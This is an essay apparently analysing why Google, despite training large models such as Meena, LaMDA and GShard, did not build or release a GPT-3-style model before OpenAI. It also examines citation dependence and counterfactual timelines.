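Patterson and colleagues explain that Google trains large models on dedicated supercomputers with their own network, separate from the computers that run ordinary services. A three-month run would therefore have taken chips from other researchers, but it would not have slowed down Search.

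Luan has an interest in the story, though. It makes OpenAI's success during his years there look like the result of focus, and he told it while running his own start-up. He also worked at OpenAI for most of this period, so he probably knew Brain's arrangements in 2018 and 2019 secondhand. Sam Altman has made a similar comparison with OpenAI's richer rivals, arguing, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that having less compute kept OpenAI "small and focused". As chief executive, he may also have had an interest in presenting limited resources as an advantage.

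Meena is a problem for Luan's account, because its team got a full pod for 30 days. The credit system therefore allowed a run with more than a third of GPT-3's compute. A GPT-3 would have taken 2.8 times as long on the same machine, which is a harder request but of the same kind. Even if the system prevented a GPT-3 in early 2020, that wouldn't explain why nobody used a Meena-sized allocation for a general text model.

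There is also a case for spreading chips across many projects. Shazeer told Patel, in a discussion of how AI might speed up research, that even a brilliant idea that seems certain to work has about a 2 percent chance of working, so it is worth trying hundreds. A lab that had put all its chips into the best idea of 2016 would have trained an enormous LSTM. Google spread its chips around and got the transformer from a small team whose main models needed only eight GPUs.

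Brain began with the same sort of freedom. Brin recalled that when Dean was building the group inside Brin's division, he told Dean to do whatever he wanted. Dean reported that the networks could tell cats from dogs, and Brin thought that was cool. Such freedom helps researchers find out what works, but it makes it hard to get everyone to stop what they are doing once something has worked. In early 2020, it was not yet obvious that anything had worked.

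### What the machines were for

Every large run in the table except GPT-3's had a narrower purpose, such as translation or conversation, that explains its shape.

These aims affected how much compute each model received. T5 used little compute for its size, and Patterson and colleagues say one reason is that its training ran "until the accuracy is good enough" rather than until it was as high as possible. That makes sense if the goal is a good score on a test. OpenAI wanted to see what happened with more compute, so it had no obvious point at which to stop.

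Google's researchers also cared a lot about efficiency. In late 2018, they tried 15,000 variations in the search that produced the Evolved Transformer, the design Meena used. The search took 6.8 days on 200 chips and used less than 1 percent of GPT-3's compute. Patterson and colleagues estimate that it cut the carbon emissions of Meena's training by about a third. Savings like these gave Google good reason to keep looking for better designs.

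The same preference appears after GPT-3. The 2021 list of recommendations by Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, began with sparse models, which they said could use less than a tenth of the energy of large dense ones without losing accuracy. Although GPT-3 was famous for working from a few examples, they presented this ability as a possible energy saving, since the model wouldn't need retraining for each new task.

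Shazeer seems to think of size in a similar way. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, a talk to chip designers, Shazeer (2025) listed computation and parameters separately among the things language models benefit from, and wrote "logarithmic?" for the gains from each. If parameters help on their own and cost less than computation, GShard and Switch Transformer were reasonable to build. A researcher could be entirely convinced that models should get bigger and still never ask for a dense model with 175 billion parameters.

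Dean has defended this approach in hindsight. The notes to a February 2026 interview with him, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, summarize his position as "scaling wasn't blind", meaning that transformers, sparsity, better hardware and other improvements had to multiply together. His argument has merit, since today's leading models combine all of them. In making it, he also credits nearly everything Google worked on. But the argument doesn't explain why OpenAI got to GPT-3 first, because OpenAI built it with a plain dense transformer on ordinary GPUs that ran at a fifth of their peak speed.

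The best supported of the three explanations is that Google had different aims. The idea that Google doubted scale conflicts with what its researchers wrote at the time, and the idea that its chips were too scattered can't account for Meena. Google's papers state its aims, and those aims predict what it built, including the large runs.

They don't fully explain why Google's researchers, who could read about GPT-2's prompting for more than a year before GPT-3 appeared, didn't make it an aim of their own. But GPT-2 did poorly on the tasks it was prompted to do, and a general model for prompting would have competed for chips with models that had clearer uses. Even in his memo, the most ambitious proposal that has become public, Shazeer argued for a chatbot that would do the job of a search engine.

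## Why did Google keep its chatbots from the public?

Google announced Meena in January 2020 but didn't let the general public use one of its chatbots until March 2023. The main source for what happened in between is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Fox Business. Most of the people who spoke to the Journal were unnamed current or former employees. They spoke a few months after ChatGPT had made Google's caution look like a mistake, which may have affected their memories.

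### From side project to Bard

Daniel De Freitas started Meena as a side project in about 2018, when he was an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns. When his team published its paper on Meena, it also wanted to release the chatbot, at least to a limited group, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said they refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

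Noam Shazeer then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. As early as 2020, he and De Freitas also tried to get it into Google Assistant, the voice helper on Google's phones and speakers. More than 500 million people used Assistant every month, mostly for simple jobs like checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with letting LaMDA answer users' questions, but executives stopped short of a public demonstration.

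The public first saw LaMDA in May 2021, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented recordings of the conversations with Pluto and a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared the recordings only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, so the presentation was probably not part of a long-planned release.

De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated and took steps to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they thought they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

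Google may have come close to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, says Google considered releasing a version at its conference that May but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He is the only source for this account, which makes him the reason Google abandoned the release. Lemoine later published his conversations with LaMDA, and Google fired him, saying that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its data-security rules.

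OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, 68 days later, the day before Microsoft held an event about adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Some Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched", according to Fortune (2023). Google gave testers access to Bard first, then released it to the public in March 2023.

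### Safety rules and bad memories

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Defense Department contract to identify possible drone targets. One of the seven principles was that AI should be "built and tested for safety", which is vague enough that a strict reviewer could have rejected any chatbot of the time. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews, which had blocked wider releases "for various reasons over the years". Safety and fairness may therefore not have been the only objections.

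The best evidence that Google's caution was sincere comes from before ChatGPT. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes a November 2022 interview with Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google. Asked about letting people mass-produce AI-generated material without controls, Ghahramani said it would not be responsible for Google to be "the people driving that". OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later, so his answer was not an excuse for being late, as later statements by Google's executives could be.

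Executives also had the recent example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them deliberately fed it racist material. When one user asked whether it supported genocide, Tay replied "i do indeed", and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, thinks Google's executives didn't want to repeat the debacle. The Journal reports only that some employees worried about Tay. Users couldn't have retrained Meena in the same way, because its parameters stayed fixed during conversations, but they could still have provoked it into writing something offensive.

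In late 2020 the risks of language models became the subject of a public dispute. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that a large language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, like a parrot. They also warned that such models absorb prejudices from their training text and use a lot of electricity.

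Gebru's manager had approved the paper, but more senior people asked her to retract it or remove the names of its Google authors. She would do so only on conditions that Google didn't accept, and she lost her job. Gebru says Google fired her, which Google denies. Google also said the research wasn't rigorous enough. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest, according to MacKenzie.

After this, releasing a large language model would have been awkward for Google, because reporters would have linked any offensive output to the dispute. But according to the Journal, Google had already refused to release Meena when the dispute began, so Gebru's departure can explain only the later caution. Similarly, the Lemoine affair can explain only what happened in 2022.

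### Was the chatbot good enough?

Google's spokesman also said that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. That was true of LaMDA. Even after fine-tuning, it often made factual claims that no reliable source supported. People who used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that it sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

Several writers, including the novelist Robin Sloan, tried a LaMDA writing assistant before ChatGPT came out. Sloan told O'Brien that such systems impress you at first and then disappoint "in a thousand little ways". Other writers in the trial found it useful for research, such as finding a verb for what fireflies do, but it wrote dull sentences full of clichés.

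Pichai gave the same explanation in October 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that, in a different world, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but that it "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared. NDTV reported that he meant the chatbot that an engineer had thought was sentient. But Ghahramani's answer from November 2022 doesn't sound as if he expected a launch in a few months. Pichai's estimate fits better with Lemoine's claim that Google had already considered a release that May.

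Bard is the main problem for this explanation, because it had plenty of issues too. Google's preview in February 2023 contained a factual error, and the company told the Journal that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. Google said LaMDA had improved over the years, but the company had also lowered its standard for a release. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company can legitimately consider what it stands to lose by waiting, and Google stood to lose much more after ChatGPT. Releasing a chatbot was also risky. Microsoft, for example, had to limit the length of conversations with its new Bing after users reported disturbing replies.

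The argument that the chatbot wasn't ready is also weak for the earliest request to release it. The Meena team would have accepted a limited release like GPT-2's, which OpenAI had first offered to researchers, and researchers don't need a finished product.

### The cost of an answer

Running a large chatbot is expensive. LaMDA needs about 400 times as much computation per token as the larger version of BERT, and it writes several candidate replies for each one it uses. Google could afford to run BERT on its search queries, but running LaMDA on all of them in 2021 would have cost far more.

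However, there is little evidence that cost influenced Google's decisions. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien in early 2023 that ChatGPT's queries cost too much for it to seriously threaten Google's search business, but he was an outsider discussing OpenAI's chatbot, not Google's. Cost might have kept LaMDA out of Search or Assistant, but it wouldn't have prevented a small public trial, because Google could have limited the number of users.

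### Search advertising

Google makes most of its money from advertisements next to search results. MacKenzie puts this income at nearly $200 billion in 2024, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. Google earns this money when people click on sponsored links, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on them.

Google could have feared for this business because a bad chatbot might make people trust the company less, or because a good one might replace the search engine. The Journal's sources support the first explanation more directly. They said the controversies over AI had left executives wary of what public demonstrations could do to Google's reputation and its search advertising.

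But executives had also heard the second argument. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionize how people search, and Shazeer's memo predicted that Meena could replace the search engine. When Bard arrived, Google was careful to distinguish it from search. Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported that the head of Bard told staff it was "not search".

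Niki Parmar, one of the transformer's inventors, had a simpler explanation. Parmar told the Financial Times that Google was an amazing place, but "they wanted to optimise for the existing ...". Even if nobody at Google was afraid of chatbots, managers could have found it more worthwhile to improve the company's very profitable search engine.

### The antitrust case

The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020 for illegally protecting its monopoly in search, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make Google the default. At a hearing in April 2023, the government's lead lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, used ChatGPT as a new argument. According to BusinessWorld, he asked, "Would we have seen ChatGPT six years earlier?" and added that nobody could answer that. The answer is almost certainly no, because six years before ChatGPT was November 2016, seven months before Google published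 the transformer. A delay of a year or two is much more plausible.

At the trial that autumn, the government argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and had held it back for fear of losing its monopoly. In *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, Alba and Nylen (2023) explain that proving this would have helped to show harm to consumers, and that similar arguments had worked in the case that broke up AT&T in the 1980s. The government's lawyers tried to show that Google had long had the people and technology for AI search, and pointed to how quickly it released its own tools once Microsoft began to compete.

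Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, replied under oath that Google had felt it was "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". He said the company had been developing it gradually in private. Alba and Nylen note that executives played down Google's AI in court while boasting about it to investors.

Both sides therefore agreed that Google had kept a working technology to itself, but disagreed about why. The speed of Bard's launch shows that Google had most of what it needed by late 2022. It doesn't establish the motive, because a company that had waited for safety reasons might also have hurried once a rival had released a chatbot anyway.

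Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, which set the remedies, lists four harms from Google's exclusive contracts, and withholding a chatbot is not among them. The contracts shut rivals out of much of the market, denied them user data, reduced the incentive to invest and innovate in search, and let Google raise advertising prices.

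The harm to innovation comes closest to the government's theory. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2024) had argued that Google's conduct reduced its own incentive to innovate. But when Mehta explained how the contracts had discouraged investment, his examples were Microsoft, Apple and possible new competitors, not Google's own research.

Mehta also noted that no witness at the 2023 trial had testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. The lack of such testimony a year after ChatGPT's release makes it harder to believe that executives were suppressing Meena in 2020 to protect Search, although Google's witnesses had strong reasons not to mention such a threat. By 2025 the threat was still mostly a forecast. Google was tracking whether chatbots took queries away from Search, and an executive testified that Google's own chatbot app was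 not doing so to a significant degree. But an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

Mehta did find that Google had operated without genuine competition in search for more than ten years. This supports a milder explanation than the government's, and it also fits what Google's executives said about safety. A bad chatbot could have damaged a business worth well over $100 billion a year, while Google lost almost nothing by waiting as long as no rival had released a good one. Executives who sincerely worried about safety therefore had little reason to set those worries aside. Once ChatGPT was out, Google had more to lose by waiting, and it released a flawed chatbot within four months.

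### What outsiders could use

OpenAI and Google announced comparable models in these years but gave outsiders very different access to them.

| Model | Date | What outsiders got at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | A small version, then larger ones |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | A paper and sample conversations |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Access for developers |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | Two recorded conversations |
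| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | Free use for anyone online |
| Bard (Google) | February 2023 | Access for testers, then for the public in March |

Developers who got access to GPT-3 quickly found that it could write long passages of convincing text and working computer code. Nobody outside Google could explore Meena this way. Even Facebook's researchers had only its published conversations. Outsiders could use LaMDA only in limited trials like Sloan's, so they had little basis for building a product on it, investing in a competitor or demanding rules for it.

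Google reacted more strongly to ChatGPT than to its own model. It had LaMDA for more than a year without reorganizing its products around it. Within two months of ChatGPT's release, Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response. The Justice Department described an internal "code red" to put generative AI into every major product.

If release is the test, Google had not produced a GPT-scale model by November 2022, even though it had finished training one more than a year before. Although Google kept LaMDA private, De Freitas and Shazeer took their know-how with them when they left, and their start-up released its own chatbots in 2022.

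## How much of Google's work followed from OpenAI's results?

Google did not release its chatbots, but it published most of the research behind them, and OpenAI's researchers made good use of it. OpenAI also published its results, so Google could use them too. The citations in the two companies' papers are the most accessible evidence of what each learned from the other, but they are easy to misread.

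### What GPT-1 took from Google

GPT-1 combined a network design with a training method, and Google researchers had worked on both. Radford and colleagues wrote that their model "largely follows the original transformer work". For the decoder-only version, they cited the Wikipedia paper by Liu and colleagues, which had come out five months earlier.

The training method was to pre-train a network on plain text and then fine-tune it. Radford and colleagues named two earlier projects as the closest to theirs. In one, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google pre-trained an LSTM as a language model in 2015 and fine-tuned it to classify text. The other was by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, who worked outside Google.

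Radford and colleagues also measured how much each ingredient mattered, averaging the scores on eight tasks.

| Version of GPT-1 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 74.7 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 59.9 |

Pre-training raised GPT-1's score by about 15 points, and using a transformer instead of an LSTM raised it by between 5 and 6. The LSTM had one layer and the transformer had 12, so a better LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Still, OpenAI built GPT-1 largely out of Google's published work, and it's hard to see how the model could have appeared in June 2018 without that work.

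OpenAI's own contributions included testing what its first GPT model could do before any fine-tuning. To test whether it could judge film reviews, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end of each review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. The model got steadily better at tests like this during pre-training.

### BERT's debt to GPT-1

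Google's BERT appeared four months after GPT-1. Devlin and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately kept many of BERT's design choices as close to GPT-1's as possible to allow a fair comparison.

Google's researchers gave the smaller BERT the same number of layers and total size as GPT-1. They also copied GPT-1's activation function, the simple operation a network applies to numbers between multiplications. The original transformer set negative numbers to zero, while GPT-1 and BERT used a smoother curve called GELU. Both models trained on the same collection of books for a million steps, but BERT also trained on Wikipedia and processed four times as many words per step. The smaller BERT averaged 79.6 on the GLUE language tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1.

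GPT-1 had a limited influence on BERT. Devlin and colleagues would presumably have chosen some of BERT's settings differently if GPT-1 hadn't existed. But they took their transformer from Google's Tensor2Tensor software and traced the idea of filling in blanks to a 1953 method for measuring readability. For fine-tuning, they cited Dai and Le's 2015 paper alongside GPT-1. Nothing about the larger BERT, which had three times as many parameters, came from matching OpenAI's model.

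GPT-1 probably led Google to produce BERT sooner, by showing that pre-training and fine-tuning worked well with a transformer. But BERT came out only four months after GPT-1, which is a short time to design, train and write up a model, so part of the project may already have been under way. OpenAI's example also did not move Google toward GPT-style models, since Devlin and colleagues saw left-to-right reading as a mistake and designed BERT to correct it.

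### GPT-2 in Google's papers

T5 came out in October 2019, eight months after GPT-2. Raffel and colleagues wrote that T5's text-to-text format was inspired by three earlier attempts to treat all language tasks as one kind of problem. GPT-2 was one of them. Another turned every task into question answering, and the third turned every task into picking out a stretch of text.

The same paper offers a little evidence of where Google's belief in scale came from. Raffel and colleagues wrote that neural networks often improve simply by getting larger and training on more data, and cited eight works in support. Four were Google's own: the 2016 language models, the 2017 mixture of experts, Mesh TensorFlow and GPipe. GPT-2 was the only one from OpenAI, and the argument for larger models would have been much the same without it.

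In the Meena paper, Adiwardana and colleagues mentioned GPT-2 mostly to show that Meena was larger and had trained on more text. They also tested DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft had made by training GPT-2 further on Reddit conversations.

Meena drew mostly on earlier work at Google. Its encoder-decoder design went back to a 2014 paper that Ilya Sutskever co-wrote while he worked there. Some of the test conversations came from a 2015 chatbot paper by Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and Le also worked on Meena. Daniel De Freitas started the project in about 2018, before GPT-2 existed. OpenAI published its scaling laws five days before Google announced Meena, too late to affect a model that had already trained for a month.

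### A citation that came after the training run

GShard shows most clearly why a citation doesn't prove dependence. Lepikhin and colleagues cited GPT-3 in their first sentence, as one of six works showing that larger networks bring better results. But Google had trained the GShard model in April 2020, a month before GPT-3 came out, so unless somebody had told the team about GPT-3 privately, they added the citation after their main experiment was over.

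They also cited GPT-3 when explaining why they used a sparse design. They gave it and GPipe as examples of the straightforward way to make a model bigger, which slows every training step.

OpenAI's scaling laws are a more plausible influence on GShard, since the team had three months to read them before the run. Lepikhin and colleagues cited them, together with other work, for the finding that quality follows a power law in data, compute and model size. The scaling laws may have made it easier to justify giving the team a TPU pod. But the plan did not come from them, because Shazeer had wanted a trillion-parameter mixture of experts since 2017 and the scaling laws were about dense models.

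Researchers may cite earlier work because they built on it, because they want to beat it, or because they think readers would complain if they left it out. A citation is good evidence of dependence only when it comes with a specific choice that would otherwise have been different, such as the size of the smaller BERT. Missing citations don't prove independence either, because researchers also learn from conversations and new colleagues. For example, the Google team that built the 2016 language models thanked Sutskever for his help after he had left for OpenAI, which a count of cited papers would miss.

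### What LaMDA's team acknowledged

In their LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged OpenAI's influence more openly than earlier Google teams. They wrote that their study of model size was "inspired by recent work on the scaling laws of neural language models", and included GPT-3 in that work. They compared the opening lines that gave LaMDA a role, such as Mount Everest, to GPT-3's prompts. In their introduction, they described GPT-3's few-shot learning and Meena's results, and said "these successes" had inspired them to train LaMDA.

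The LaMDA paper does not show that LaMDA was Google's copy of GPT-3. Its scaling study compared three finished sizes of the model, a much smaller matter than the decision to build it. Its introduction gives as much credit to Meena, an earlier name for the same project, as to GPT-3. Thoppilan and colleagues also published the paper in January 2022, eight months after Google had announced LaMDA, and by then any paper on a large language model would have opened with GPT-3.

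LaMDA was 50 times larger than Meena, and half of its training data was general text. GPT-3 could explain both differences. Meena's team had already planned to keep lowering perplexity, and a larger model would have needed more text, so Google would probably have built a larger successor without GPT-3. But the jump straight to 137 billion parameters looks much more like a response to GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

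### The models after GPT-3

From September 2021, Google's papers no longer leave much doubt about OpenAI's influence. The table compares three Google models and one from DeepMind with GPT-3. The compute figures for GLaM and PaLM are estimated as 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Results from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
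| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 71.2 percent on TriviaQA |
| FLAN (Google) | September 2021 | 137 billion | about 3.6 × 10^23, for its base model | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests without examples |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 | Beat earlier language models on 100 of 124 tasks |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 1,200 billion, of which 97 billion per token | about 3.5 × 10^23 | Higher average than GPT-3 on 29 tests |
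| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | about 2.5 × 10^24 | Beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 tests |

The title of the FLAN paper, "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners", was modeled on that of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". Wei and colleagues argued that instruction training could remove the need for examples in the prompt. On six tests, FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with examples by a large margin. FLAN pursued OpenAI's goal of a model that handles a new task from a prompt alone, but its method of fine-tuning on many labeled tasks was close to what Google had done with T5.

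GLaM was a mixture of experts in the line of GShard and Switch Transformer, but its team tested it in a new way, using tests from the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's prompting procedure so that the scores would be comparable. They presented GLaM as a more efficient alternative to GPT-3, with better average results for a third of the energy.

That saving needs some care. GLaM used about 97 billion parameters on each token and trained on 600 billion tokens, which gives

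6 × (97 × 10^9) × (600 × 10^9) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

slightly more than GPT-3. The energy saving therefore can't have come from doing less arithmetic in total. Google's newer TPU v4 chips and more efficient software must account for much of it. Sparsity did halve the computation needed to run the finished model.

Andrew Dai and Quoc Le wrote a paper on pre-training that OpenAI used as a starting point for GPT-1. Six years after it was published, both worked on GLaM, helping Google to catch up with GPT-3.

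PaLM is the nearest of these to GPT-3 in form, a dense decoder that Google trained on 780 billion tokens with about eight times GPT-3's compute. The PaLM paper aimed to understand how scale affects few-shot learning, which was the subject of the GPT-3 paper, and it credited GPT-3 with showing that very large language models could learn this way. Jacob Devlin, who had argued in 2018 that left-to-right reading was a handicap, was one of PaLM's lead authors.

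Google had compared its models with OpenAI's before, but in 2018 Devlin and colleagues used tests that academics had written to show that their own approach was better. In GLaM and PaLM, Google's researchers accepted OpenAI's approach and tried to do it better.

### What DeepMind did with the same chips

DeepMind is a useful comparison because it had the same parent company as Google Brain and used the same hardware. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, in a Google data center in Georgia. Gopher was a dense left-to-right model for general text that used almost twice as much compute as GPT-3. DeepMind finished it seven months after GPT-3 became public.

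Brain's large language model that autumn was Switch Transformer, a sparse descendant of T5 trained to fill in gaps in text. Brain and DeepMind could both read the same OpenAI paper and had access to enough TPUs, but only DeepMind had a GPT-scale model by the end of the year. That difference is hard to explain by hardware, and it fits the view that Brain's researchers had other aims.

DeepMind also began scaling up language models before GPT-3 was public. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, has said that colleagues started this work soon after he arrived, as a tool for AI safety research. DeepMind then went further because of GPT-3, which he said "did add an organizational push". It is debatable whether DeepMind started independently of OpenAI, since Irving had just come from there.

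Publication dates can also be misleading. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, so anyone who judged the company by its papers in the summer of 2021 would have thought it had no model to rival GPT-3.

### Cottier's estimate: six months

In 2022, Ben Cottier of the research organization Rethink Priorities studied how the ability to make models like GPT-3 had spread from one developer to others. His study, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most careful attempt to put a number on OpenAI's influence.

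He built a database of such models and wrote case studies of nine, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which was a dense model trained to predict text from left to right using at least 10^23 FLOP. The other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. He also questioned people who had worked on large language models.

For smaller developers, he found that the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering experience. Google and DeepMind had plenty of computing resources and experienced engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they seemed to lack insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Google's own papers agree with this, at least on usefulness.

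Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at both Google and DeepMind by 6 months. His 90 percent interval ran from 1 to 18 months.

He began by asking when somebody would have been expected to produce a GPT-3 if OpenAI hadn't, and combined three answers.

| Method | Delay after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | about 25 months | 30% |
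| Upper range of that growth | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

He then used his judgment to lower this to six months, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models like BERT, told him that GPT-3 had been impressive engineering but not a surprise. Another reason was that leading laboratories had become increasingly interested in pre-trained language models since 2018, which a trend in compute would not fully capture.

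### How far to trust the number

The final average of 11 months depends on rough estimates. The 25 months in the first row is an average of five ways of extending the trend, which gave delays from 9 to 75 months. Leaving out the 75 lowers the final average to about 9 months. The second row, which has the most weight, comes from looking at a graph and noticing that models with ten times the expected compute were fairly common.

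A bigger problem is that Cottier's three examples of such models all came from Google. They were Meena, which used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted, a 2014 recurrent translation model, and Google's 2016 translation system. The 2016 system was more than 300 times above the trend, and Cottier set it aside as too extreme to guide anyone's expectations. The trend for the whole field is a poor guide to a company that repeatedly exceeded it, and we can't use it to determine whether Google would have used its next big run for a general language model or for more translation.

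The interviews don't show whether Google planned to build a model of GPT-3's scale. Cottier based his figure partly on comments from three people, and Turc is the only one he identifies as having worked on language models at Google outside DeepMind. Turc said Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI, but "it's unclear to me whether it would have been a priority". Cottier wrote that he knew almost nothing about Google's or DeepMind's plans at the time, and widened his interval for that reason.

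Cottier also drew on the lack of announcements from other developers. Nobody announced a GPT-3-like model until the Korean company Naver did so a year after GPT-3. That was more than enough time to start from scratch, so he inferred that other developers had probably begun only after reading about GPT-3. But Gopher had existed for months by then, unannounced. OpenAI had also delayed publishing its own results. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that it finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper. If a rival had been holding back a similar model in the spring of 2020, outsiders might not have known. Cottier thought it less than 50 percent likely that such a model existed, since none came out in the following six months either.

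It isn't clear which event sped up Google's work. OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and for about six weeks hardly anybody searched for the name. Interest shot up in mid-July 2020, when people with early access posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Google's researchers could have reacted to the paper, to the excitement in July or to something they had heard earlier, and Cottier couldn't separate their effects.

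Six months is a reasonable guess for how much OpenAI sped up Google's move to larger language models, which was already under way. It's probably too low for the change in what the models were for, because none of Google's published work before GPT-3 had been aimed at few-shot prompting, so there was no trend to extend. He also assumed that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would still have existed, so his estimate doesn't cover everything that would have been missing without OpenAI.

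### Before, alongside or after

The table compares each Google project with the OpenAI result most likely to have influenced it. "Alongside" means Google had done the main training run before OpenAI's result became public, even if Google's paper came out later.

| Google work | OpenAI result | Timing | Visible effect of OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | GPT-1 | Before | None |
| Wikipedia decoder | GPT-1 | Before | None |
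| BERT | GPT-1 | After | Size of the smaller model, activation function, main rival |
| Mesh TensorFlow language models | GPT-2 | Before | None |
| T5 | GPT-2 | After | One of three inspirations for the text format |
| Meena | Scaling laws | Alongside | None |
| GShard | GPT-3 | Alongside | Citations only |
| Switch Transformer | GPT-3 | After | Little, since the design continued T5 and GShard |
| LaMDA | GPT-3 | After | Probably its size, possibly its general text |
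| FLAN, GLaM and PaLM | GPT-3 | After | Their purpose, and much of how Google tested them |

T5 and PaLM both came after OpenAI's results, but OpenAI influenced them to very different degrees. T5 would have needed a few changes to its introduction if GPT-2 had never appeared, while Google would have needed another reason to build PaLM if OpenAI had not published its results.

Some of the Google projects least influenced by OpenAI were very large, so Google did not need OpenAI to persuade it that large models were worth the expense. But the dense Google models that researchers prompted to do general tasks all came after GPT-3.

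## What would Google probably have built without OpenAI, and when?

Google was training very large models before GPT-3 was published, so it probably would have built something similar eventually. How long that would have taken depends on whether we imagine removing only GPT-3 or all of OpenAI. If only GPT-3 were missing, Google could still have learned from GPT-2 and OpenAI's scaling laws. It would have had neither if OpenAI had never existed, but some of OpenAI's researchers might have worked at Google instead.

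### Three histories

If OpenAI had published GPT-2 and the scaling laws but kept its later work private, Google's researchers would still have known from February 2019 that a left-to-right model could attempt tasks from a prompt. From January 2020 they could have estimated how much more compute would improve such a model's text prediction. But they would have lacked the evidence that prompting becomes really useful at a hundred times GPT-2's size.

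Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped Google up by six months. That estimate roughly applies to this scenario, since he assumed that GPT-1 and GPT-2 still existed. OpenAI would have had trouble keeping such a secret because researchers moved between labs. Geoffrey Irving had already left OpenAI for DeepMind, and David Luan later left OpenAI for Google.

If nobody had founded OpenAI, and its researchers had worked at universities, start-ups and other companies, Google would still have had the transformer, the Wikipedia decoder and the Mesh TensorFlow language models, as well as Baidu's 2017 results on how error falls with more data. But it would have had no GPT-1 to compare BERT with, no example of general prompting and no scaling laws for transformers.

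Without OpenAI, the researchers who believed in scale would also have been spread across different employers, mostly without the computing power to test the idea. They would probably have written separate, smaller papers. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan described his job at OpenAI as persuading very good researchers to gather around a few ideas and finish them. Early on, he had to explain why OpenAI was more than a smaller Google Brain.

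In the last of the three histories, nobody founds OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever and others like him stay at Google. Google still lacks the results OpenAI published, but it keeps some of the people who helped produce them. This is the only history in which Google might have built a model like GPT-3 sooner than OpenAI did.

People sometimes disagree about how much OpenAI mattered because they are imagining different histories. They can reasonably expect a delay of months if they imagine only GPT-3 missing, and of years if they imagine GPT-2 missing as well.

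### Extending the compute trend

One way to put a date on Google's own GPT-3 is to extend the growth of its training runs. The larger 2017 transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and Meena took 1.12 × 10^23. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(1.12 × 10^23 / 2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 12.3.

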